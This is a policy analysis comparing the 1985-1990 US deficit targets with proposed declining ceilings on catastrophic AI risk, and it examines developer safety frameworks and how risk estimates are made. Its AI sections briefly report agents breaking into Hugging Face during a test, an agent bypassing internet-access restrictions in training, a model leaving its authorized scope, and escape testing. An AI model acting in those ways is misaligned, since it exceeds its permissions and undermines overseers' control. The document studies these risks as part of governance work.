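Much of the improvement before then came from economic growth. Between calendar 1986 and 1989, the deficit fell by 2.3 percent of GNP, but by only 0.6 percent after correcting for the business cycle. Social Security's surplus grew by about 0.6 percent of GNP over roughly the same period. These figures use somewhat different accounting, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough estimate. But after accounting for growth and the payroll taxes from 1983, there is little visible improvement in the rest of the budget.

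Mitchell's own figures also weaken his claim about domestic spending. Over Reagan's two terms, domestic spending grew by 0.53 percent a year after inflation, more slowly than the 1.09 percent under the deficit targets. Domestic discretionary spending fell by 1.24 percent a year over the two terms but rose by 1.01 percent a year under the targets. The deep domestic cuts came in Reagan's first years, before the law existed. Much of the slowdown in total spending after 1985 therefore came from defense, the part of the budget most likely to shrink without a deficit law.

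The law also had drawbacks. Robert Kuttner, a writer on economic policy, told the Los Angeles Times in October 1990 (*Ax Gramm-Rudman-Hollings?*) that the law had made sense around 1985 as a way to force Reagan to choose between his tax policy and his military buildup, but that by 1990 it had become "a chronic way of paralyzing government". Chari and Miller similarly complained of poor decisions and of how long the budget process took.

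### What drove the result each year

The two cases look different when the deficit is broken down by year:

| Fiscal year | Change in the deficit ($ billion) | Main reasons for the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | +8.9 | The cap on the first sequester kept the cuts small |
| 1987 | −71.5 | Revenue grew, and one-time effects supplied about half of the fall |
| 1988 | +5.4 | Congress raised the target and replaced the sequester with a negotiated package |
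| 1989 | −3.1 | OMB's low forecast avoided a sequester |
| 1990 | +68.4 | The economy weakened, rescue costs grew, and both offices' forecasts were far too low |
| 1991 | +48.3 | A recession began, and Congress replaced the targets |

The whole fall in the deficit between 1986 and 1989 happened in 1987, when it dropped by $71.5 billion. It would be a mistake to credit Gramm-Rudman-Hollings with most of that drop, because there was no automatic trigger that year and the largest one-time effect came from a tax reform that Congress did not design to meet the target. The target did give Congress a reason to sell assets and accept early loan repayments, but those savings were the least likely to last.

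The evidence for restraint is stronger for 1988 and 1989, when the deficit hardly changed. CBO had expected existing policies to add $35 billion to the deficit over those two years, so a flat deficit was an improvement. This fits the finding by Hahm and colleagues that the law became more effective after 1987. The official record for these years looks better than it should because Congress raised the targets. The deficit would have exceeded the original targets by $47 billion in 1988 and $80 billion in 1989.

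Forecasts mattered most in 1989 and 1990. Reischauer found that OMB's budget projections differed more from CBO's estimates of the same budgets after the law took effect, which suggests the targets encouraged optimistic forecasts as well as lower spending. OMB's optimism helped Congress avoid a sequester in 1989, but it mattered much less to the 1990 result because CBO's deficit forecast was also far too low.

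The law probably kept annual spending in the late 1980s tens of billions of dollars lower than it would otherwise have been, mostly in defense and other exposed programs. The $59 billion estimate is plausible as an upper figure for 1989, since much of the restraint in defense might have happened anyway. An effect of that size would have been worthwhile, but the shocks of 1990 were larger.

The largest savings one might credit to the law came from the 1990 deal that ended it, since the threat of a sequester helped bring the negotiators together. In the 2008 paper, Auerbach observes that American budget rules stop working once they require much more than Congress wants to do. The 1990 deal fits this description, because Congress accepted a substantial part of the savings and abandoned the schedule that required the rest.

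## Limits on AI risk and how they have been revised

No declining AI risk ceiling appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for one. A few researchers have proposed fixed ceilings. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Developers and governments have already loosened some of their commitments and tightened others.

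### Ceilings on the probability of harm

Some other industries have numerical ceilings on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

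The closest equivalent for AI is a proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. It suggests that the US government could require each leading company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent per month. Existential risk here mainly means the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI or dies out. Several outside assessors, each with an employee's access to the company, would estimate the risk for a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, much as the 1985 deficit law averaged the forecasts of OMB and CBO.

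The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40 percent is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

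A monthly ceiling limits the total risk only if something also limits the number of months and companies. If three companies each used their full 1 percent for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 percent. After 30 months it would be 60 percent. The forecasters call the threshold "enormously high". Per hour, the threshold is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

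They would also let the United States relax the ceiling if China accelerated its AI development. They would set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average because they expect the risk to be lower early on and higher later. A declining ceiling would get stricter over the period when they expect the risk to grow.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, used the project's example to work out when a constant ceiling is feasible. Gan's model has a ceiling of close to 1 percent a month and a deadline that lets development run at most 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The two limits can conflict:

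- Without new safety knowledge, the final model's monthly risk is about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down that far means halving it almost six times.
- If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months.
- Development can last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay.

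Since 17 is about 57 percent of 30, the company can stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as in the model. By the same arithmetic, each time a declining ceiling halved, the company would need about 2.9 more months of all-out safety research.

Gan also describes a policy that comes close to this minimum. The company first does only safety research, then starts its original development path later than planned. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can follow that path with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for safety. In the least favorable case in which this works, the total chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

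Other proposals call for a ceiling on risk but don't specify a number. *CENTRY* (2026) divides an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, and requires the total estimated risk to stay within that budget. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes that companies building certain powerful systems submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. National authorities would have to approve the assessment before a company could deploy its system.

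### What developers use instead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities by level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI had to apply stronger safeguards once the model reached the threshold, but it could still release it. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's developer had begun fixing them. The same ability can be used for attack or defense, which is one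 reason a company might not want a threshold to work as a ban.

The limits discussed so far compare like this:

| Limit | What it measures | Maximum | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | Chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | In use |
| UK nuclear power | A member of the public's chance of death | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | In use |
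| AI Futures Project | Existential risk from one AI company | 1 in 100 per month | Proposed |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | What a model can do | No probability | In use |

Capability thresholds are easier to apply than limits on risk because a company can test whether a model finds security flaws but has no comparable test for the probability of a catastrophe. But a threshold doesn't measure the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Even if a company met every requirement, the total risk could rise because it was running more models or its safeguards worked less well than expected.

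*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies marginal risk as a second substitute for a ceiling. Marginal risk is the extra risk from a model compared with some baseline, and developers use different baselines. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company can say its own similar model adds little risk. Each release can then look acceptable while total risk keeps growing, just as spending can grow despite budget "cuts" measured from a rising baseline.

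A December 2025 review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave one developer a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining the term. The reviewers wanted it to state a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. They accepted that the science was immature but pointed out that the company would be operating with some tolerance whether or not it stated one.

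It is not obvious who should set a ceiling on AI risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) collected the views of 166 experts in 2024, who generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. According to the report, it was also unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

### Acceptable risk under the EU code

The European Union asks AI companies to define acceptable risk for themselves. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for the developers of the most advanced models, written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and others. A company that signs the code makes a series of commitments about systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect society as a whole:

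1. It writes down its criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable.
2. It uses those criteria to judge the risks from its model.
3. It decides on the basis of that judgment whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model.
4. It applies safeguards throughout the model's life to keep the risks acceptable.

The code does not set a maximum probability. A company can define its criteria as a series of capability tiers, so the code is compatible with the thresholds developers were already using. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a template based mainly on the code, with one section for deciding whether risk is acceptable and another for estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

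The third commitment is the strongest because it ties the decision whether to proceed to the company's judgment of the risk. But the company also writes the criteria, so it could respond to a rising risk by changing them. The code makes such a change easier for outsiders to notice, but the criteria are still much easier to revise than the deficit targets, which took an act of Congress to change.

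### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

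Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has sections on a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

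Anthropic's main argument was about competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reports that it also cited the lack of effective regulation.

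Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless, and many expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because a lone pause does little good if less careful companies take the lead. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because of ordinary commercial rivalry. A promise to pause only if the other leading developers did the same would have dealt with the problem from the start. Anthropic loosened the limit when keeping it looked burdensome,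 as Congress did with the deficit targets in 1987, though unlike Congress it needed nobody else's agreement.

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, four of them after version 3.0. Such frequent revision makes it hard for anyone to rely on what the policy will require in two or three years. It isn't bad in itself, since the technology changes quickly and some revisions may have made the policy stricter.

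### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that these dates moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

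The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Congress made a similar last-minute change to its deficit targets in 1987. The European Commission's reason for the delay was practical, as the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. Enforcing the original date would have left companies guessing what the rules required.

This case shows that a legislature can write an AI deadline into law and then postpone it shortly before it arrives. The case is only indirectly relevant to a ceiling on catastrophic risk, because the high-risk rules mostly concern ordinary harms such as discrimination and unsafe products, and the EU changed the dates without raising any limit on risk.

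### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs.

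The first detailed changes came on 29 September, in guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended checking training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and automatically pausing a run when a monitor detects dangerous behavior. The guidelines did not cover deployment, and OpenAI was still developing a framework to turn them into formal rules.

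By 18 November the company had adopted much more. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it listed several changes to its practice:

- It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation.
- It has its strongest models try to escape from these systems, to find weaknesses.
- It monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.
- It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.
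- It has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

These changes are stricter than OpenAI's earlier practice, so a revision after an incident need not loosen a company's limits. They govern the company's practices but do not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. In September the company had called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December.

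### Pauses without a ceiling

Both companies also slowed down in 2026, although neither had a ceiling that forced it to. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

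OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run, the company stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

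On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no specific incident had caused the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised to extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

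METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, progress that used to take a year would take about 26 weeks. A six-week delay would raise that to about 32 weeks, which is still faster than the earlier pace.

These pauses are good evidence that developers can hold back without a binding schedule. The critics who expected Anthropic to do nothing costly were probably too pessimistic, although its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not see the delay as a serious cost. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost but still considers its standards "woefully inadequate".

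Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong in a real system or a test. A probability ceiling is supposed to take effect before anything goes wrong, based on a forecast. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to this, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Both companies now want common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and outside evaluators within AI companies. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. The essay does not propose specific thresholds.

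On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One shared measure would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, much as Anthropic had cited competition when it gave up its pledge.

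OpenAI's limits would change as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. If safeguards improved fast enough, the limit on capability could rise while the probability of catastrophe stayed constant or even fell. But nobody could confirm that without estimating the probability.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk come mostly from the judgment of forecasters, researchers and company executives. The AI Futures Project offers its 75 percent figure as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to make safe. Gan's results depend on the same judgments, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk.

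Other estimates are much lower. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, depending on the question's wording. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they cannot simply be averaged.

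The differences are large enough to decide whether a ceiling has any effect. Suppose that three companies share the risk equally and that it is constant over an 18-month period of full-speed development:

| Chance of catastrophe over 18 months | Average monthly risk per company | Under a 1 percent ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 percent | 2.6 percent | The companies must cut the risk by more than half |
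| 25 percent | 0.5 percent | No change required |
| 10 percent | 0.2 percent | No change required |

The highest monthly risk in the table is 13 times the lowest. An assessor who believed the first row would order a drastic slowdown, while one who believed the last row would let all three companies continue at full speed. OMB and CBO never disagreed this much about a deficit. Even in October 1989, CBO's forecast was only about a fifth higher than OMB's.

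Experience would do little to settle the disagreement. If each of the three companies ran a 1 percent risk every month, they would still have a 70 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 0.1 percent, the chance would be 96 percent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the lower estimate, so it would be weak evidence for that estimate.

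The risk also depends on what developers do. Amodei objects to treating it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because careful training, testing and monitoring can change the odds. An assessor would therefore have to predict both how a company's models will behave and how well the company will follow its own safety plans. The AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors to find their AI safe, and warns that it would be difficult to build an institution able to resist.

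## What the deficit targets suggest for a declining AI risk ceiling

The deficit targets come from a single budget law and offer only an analogy for a declining AI risk ceiling. Still, a hypothetical ceiling that follows the same path shows how much extra risk a postponement can allow.

### A hypothetical ceiling of 1 percent a year

Suppose that a government had limited the chance of an AI catastrophe to 1 percent in 1986 and then lowered the limit in step with the deficit targets. The $171.9 billion target for 1986 stands for 1 percent, so the $144 billion target for 1987 stands for 0.84 percent. The last column imagines that the risk followed actual deficits, which come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*, an official publication whose figures differ slightly from older counts. All of the numbers are percentages, and none of them is an estimate of real AI risk:

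| Year | 1985 schedule | 1987 schedule | If risk had followed actual deficits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 1987 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 1988 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 1989 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 1990 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0.37 | 1.57 |
| 1992 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| 1993 | 0 | 0 | 1.48 |
| **Simple sum** | **3.09** | **4.58** | **9.97** |
| **Chance of a catastrophe by the end of 1993** | **3.06** | **4.50** | **9.55** |

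The final row is a little lower than the sum of the yearly risks because it counts only the first catastrophe. It equals 1 minus the product of each year's chance of getting through safely.

The 1987 law moved the zero year back by only two years, but it raised the allowed total by almost half. If a government freezes a ceiling for a year and then resumes the same decline, it adds an extra year at the frozen level. A freeze therefore adds the most to the total early on, when the ceiling is still high. A freeze at 0.84 percent adds 0.84 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for a freeze at 0.21 percent.

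Congress loosened the targets again in 1990. With Social Security counted, as in the earlier targets, the new targets bring the eight-year total to about 7.9 percent. A constant ceiling of 1 percent would have allowed 8 percent.

The government partly made up for its missed deficit targets by running surpluses later. These totaled $559 billion in fiscal 1998 to 2001, nearly half of the $1,182 billion by which the deficits of 1986 to 1993 exceeded the original schedule. Nobody can make up for exceeding an AI risk ceiling this way, because the risk of catastrophe in a later year can't fall below zero.

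### Steep reductions left for later

People who write a schedule can take credit for its final number and leave their successors to make the cuts. In 1987 Congress scheduled its large reductions for after the next presidential election, and in 1990 it replaced them. In CBO testimony to Congress in October 1991, Reischauer said that experience suggested targets rise when they become too tough to meet. He had pointed out in CBO testimony in April 1990 that one year's miscalculation makes all the later targets unrealistic. Each new target assumes that the government reached the one before.

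Equal yearly steps could make this problem worse for AI risk. In Gan's model, each halving of the risk takes about 2.9 months of all-out safety research, whatever the starting level. Suppose that a company sits exactly at the hypothetical ceiling each year and has to get down to the next one:

| Step in the 1985 schedule | Reduction in risk | Months of all-out safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
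| 1.00 to 0.84 percent | 16 percent | 0.7 |
| 0.84 to 0.63 percent | 25 percent | 1.2 |
| 0.63 to 0.42 percent | 33 percent | 1.7 |
| 0.42 to 0.21 percent | 50 percent | 2.9 |
| 0.21 percent to zero | 100 percent | No amount is enough |

A ceiling that fell by a third each year would avoid the impossible last step. Starting at 1 percent, it would allow a total of 2.9 percent over eight years, slightly less than the original schedule, and every step would take the same 1.7 months. In the eighth year it would still allow a risk of 0.06 percent. The 2.9 months is an untested assumption, but as long as risk gets harder to reduce as it gets smaller, the schedule should make its largest cuts early and should not end at zero.

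But some back-loaded schedules have held. The 1990 spending caps also became much tighter after a presidential election. In October 1991 CBO calculated that Congress would have to cut discretionary budget authority $24.9 billion (4.6 percent) below the baseline for 1994 and $42.8 billion (7.5 percent) below it for 1995. Reischauer said that retreat was "not inevitable" if Congress planned ahead. *Budget Process* (Irving 1995), GAO testimony to the House, reported that the caps had held. Discretionary spending had fallen from 9.2 percent of GDP in 1990 to an estimated 7.2 percent in 1996. The end of the Cold War probably helped by making military cuts easier.

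The Social Security law of 1983 scheduled changes even further ahead. As Poterba and colleagues describe, it raised the retirement age gradually from 65 to 67, with the last step due in 2027. Congress has let the increase proceed.

These schedules were easier to carry out than the deficit targets. Congress could meet a cap by passing a smaller spending bill, and the retirement age rose without another vote. A declining AI risk ceiling is more like a deficit target, because someone has to find a way to meet each lower limit.

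Congress set the deficit targets for itself and could rewrite them, but an AI company could not rewrite a ceiling that Congress had put into law. The government might still loosen the ceiling to help domestic companies compete with foreign ones. There is also a better reason to leave some AI reductions for later than Congress had in 1987, because safety research may make them easier, while waiting did nothing to make a $36 billion deficit cut easier.

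### Penalties that grow with the gap

Congress kept the smallest sequester in full, about a third of the next one, and none of the two largest. Four cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. When the deficit is further above its target, the automatic cut hurts more people, and both parties gain more from canceling it.

A threat can also lose its force when the people it targets change their minds. Reischauer said in April 1990 that a sequester taking half its cuts from defense was far less daunting now that the administration was itself proposing large defense reductions. Even Reagan had been less afraid of it than the Democrats hoped. In a discussion published by Poterba and colleagues, Rudolph Penner, who ran CBO when Congress passed the law, told an October 1990 conference that Reagan had proved quite willing to sacrifice defense programs to avoid major tax increases.

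A veto protects a penalty only while the person with the veto would rather impose the penalty than give it up. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that the threat of a sequester was believable because President Bush could veto any attempt to weaken the law. Unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode him, Congress would have to accept the sequester or pass a budget he liked. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on Bush preferring a sequester to a new law, and in November 1990 he signed the law that canceled one.

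An order to stop developing a dangerous model could run into the same trouble. Under a ceiling of 0.5 percent, Gan's halving time implies these delays:

| Estimated risk | Multiple of the ceiling | Months of all-out safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 2 | 2.9 |
| 2 percent | 4 | 5.8 |
| 4 percent | 8 | 8.7 |
| 8 percent | 16 | 11.6 |

The delay grows more slowly than the gap, whereas a sequester had to remove the whole excess. But the delay in the last row is nearly as long as the 12 months that Gan's model allows. A government that feared losing the lead would be under great pressure to lift the order.

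A large AI penalty could be more believable than a large sequester for one reason. A recession raises the deficit and also gives economists a good reason to oppose spending cuts, whereas a high estimate of catastrophic risk is itself a reason to stop. This helps only if the government believes the estimate, and a company facing a year's delay would have a strong reason to dispute it.

### Forecasts without a final count

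OMB's low deficit estimate allowed Congress to avoid a sequester for fiscal 1989. A low estimate of AI risk could similarly allow a company to avoid a costly delay, so assessors would face pressure to be optimistic.

Forecasters can be under pressure even when nobody gives them an order. At the same 1990 conference, Martin Feldstein, who had been President Reagan's chief economic adviser, explained why his council had forecast 1 percent growth for early 1983. It did not want to forecast a shrinking economy, and 1 was the smallest whole number above zero. When asked why CBO had gone along with the administration's rosy forecasts in 1981, the economist Charles Schultze said that forecasters in such a job do not like to go too far against a popular president, partly because they fear losing credibility. Penner added that CBO had wrongly predicted a recession for 1979 and was more reluctant to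 be pessimistic afterward.

Penner's example is especially worrying for AI because an assessor who correctly puts this year's chance of catastrophe at 1 percent will look like an alarmist 99 times out of 100. After a few years without a catastrophe, the assessor might lower the estimate without having learned much about the risk.

Pressure may not have been the main problem with the budget forecasts. CBO had no stake in avoiding a sequester, and its deficit forecast for fiscal 1990 was still far too low. An honest AI assessor could also be badly wrong. But within about a year, everyone could see from the Treasury's final count how large the error in the deficit forecast was.

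AI risk has no such count. If one assessor puts the annual risk at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, it would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to favor the lower estimate by ten to one.

Assessors could instead predict more frequent events, such as how many times agents will get around restrictions on internet access in the next six months, or how many test attacks a monitor will miss. These predictions could be checked, so the government could give more weight to assessors who had done well. The results would be some evidence of how well an assessor understands AI systems, but turning them into a probability of catastrophe would still take judgment, because an assessor with an excellent record on small failures could be wrong about large ones.

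### Limiting decisions instead of outcomes

Irving told the House that the 1990 rules held Congress accountable for its own actions and not for the economy. She called the old sequester "an almost pure prisoners' dilemma", since a committee could make cuts and still lose money because others had not.

Rules on AI developers' decisions would have a similar advantage. An inspector can check whether a company trained a model without live internet access or waited the required time before using it to build the next one. A company can also know in advance whether it is complying. But the rules could miss a good deal:

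| Event | Ceiling on total AI risk | Rules on developers' decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company trains a more capable model | Counts | Counts |
| Users find a dangerous use for a model already on sale | Counts | Counts only if the rules require a response |
| A thief copies a model and removes its safeguards | Counts | Counts only if the company broke a security rule |
| A foreign company outside the law catches up | Counts | Does not count |

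The budget rules of 1990 had the same gap, because they did not control growth in existing benefit programs. In 1991 CBO estimated that these programs, excluding Social Security, could grow from 6.7 percent of GNP to 8.1 percent by 2001 under existing policies, entirely because of Medicare and Medicaid. The deficit reached $290.3 billion in fiscal 1992, the second year of the new rules. Supporters of a ceiling can fairly reply that people care about the total risk, which could double even if everyone followed the rules.

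The effects of individual decisions are also harder to add up for AI than for a budget. If Congress passes a $2 billion benefit and a $2 billion tax, the two roughly cancel out. Nobody can yet say how much risk another training run adds or how much risk better monitoring removes, and a flaw in one safeguard may affect several models at once. The budget record is therefore a good reason to back a risk ceiling with enforceable rules on decisions, but it doesn't show that such rules could replace the ceiling.

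### Exemptions

By 1991, according to Reischauer, the sequester wholly or partly exempted 95 percent of mandatory programs. These exemptions deepened the cuts to everything else and, Hahm and colleagues argue, gave defenders of the exempt programs no incentive to accept a deal.

A declining AI risk ceiling might exempt military systems, models already in use, or small developers. The effect on everyone else is simple to calculate:

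**Required cut for covered sources** = required cut in total risk ÷ share of the risk that is covered

If the ceiling on total risk falls by 30 percent and the law covers every source, each source has to cut its risk by 30 percent. If the law covers only half of the risk, that half has to fall by 60 percent. If it covers only 30 percent, the covered companies have to eliminate their risk. Those companies would have a strong case for changing the law, and the exempt groups would have little reason to defend it.

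The case for exemptions is that a law may not pass without them. A deficit law that threatened Social Security would have had trouble passing in 1985, and an AI law that let civilian assessors stop a military program might have the same trouble today. A ceiling that covers half the risk could still do some good.

Exemptions may do more damage to an AI ceiling than they did to the deficit targets. Canceling money for a Navy ship did not shift that spending into an exempt program such as Social Security. An AI company might be able to move a risky project into an exempt military contract or a smaller, exempt company, which would lower the covered risk without lowering the total. But a catastrophe would also endanger the exempt groups, so they have more reason to care about total risk than a pensioner had to care about the deficit.

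### Choosing the estimator and the penalty

An independent body could estimate the risk, with members whom neither the companies nor the officials promoting AI could easily remove. It might use the median of several estimates instead of the average. Suppose the ceiling is 0.6 percent a year and five assessors estimate the risk at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.6 percent. The average is 0.88 percent, which is above the ceiling. If the most worried assessor gives in to pressure and lowers the estimate to 0.6 percent, the average falls to 0.48 percent, which is below it. The median is 0.5 percent in both cases.

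But using the median would also mean ignoring the most worried assessor, even if that person had found something the others missed. And a body that can stop an industry on its own judgment may not keep public support for long. Reischauer complained that the budget rules had shifted power to the executive branch and that only "a small priesthood of unelected technicians" understood them. GAO's *Testimony on H.R. 3929 and Other Budgetary Matters* (1990) warned that budgeting by formula weakened long-term public confidence. Publishing the assessors' reasoning would help, although some of it might reveal how to misuse a model.

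A graduated penalty would avoid a jump like the one at the sequester trigger. For example, a company might have to move computing power to safety research in proportion to its overrun. It would move a tenth of its computing power if its estimated risk was 10 percent over the ceiling, half if it was 50 percent over, and all of it at twice the ceiling. Understating the risk slightly would then reduce the penalty only slightly.

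The drawback is that companies might accept a small penalty and exceed the ceiling anyway. Assessors and companies would also have reason to dispute estimates at every level of risk. Because the penalty would stop growing at twice the ceiling, the law would still need a full stop for very high estimates, which a government would find the hardest part to carry out.

The type of penalty also matters. A sequester lowered the deficit directly, but a fine would not make an AI system safer. Moving computing power to safety research, delaying a training run or restricting access to a model could reduce the risk even if the company changed nothing else. Reischauer suggested replacing the sequester with an automatic surcharge on personal and corporate income taxes, which would also have lowered the deficit and would have reached most of the people the exemptions protected.

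### Rules for changing the ceiling

A government could decide in advance which events would change the ceiling, as the 1990 law did for the deficit targets. But if the adjustments raise the ceiling to match every increase in risk, the ceiling will never limit risk.

A recession is a good reason to allow a larger deficit. A rival's recklessness is less clearly a good reason to allow more AI risk, although the AI Futures Project would permit this. A safer rule would adjust the ceiling only when the method of measuring risk changes. If a new method doubled every past estimate, the ceiling would double too and remain just as strict. Companies would then try to describe real increases in risk as changes in method, and someone would have to decide each case.

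A rule could also require a reduction instead of a level. Reischauer suggested that the law could demand $35 billion to $50 billion of deficit reduction a year, so that the amount Congress had to save would no longer depend on the economy or on forecasting errors. For AI, a company might have to lower its estimated risk by a third each year. Disagreements about the starting point would then matter less. An assessor who begins at 2.6 percent would require 1.7 percent a year later, and one who begins at 0.2 percent would require 0.13 percent. If an assessor's estimates are always twice as high as they should be, the required percentage cut is the same.

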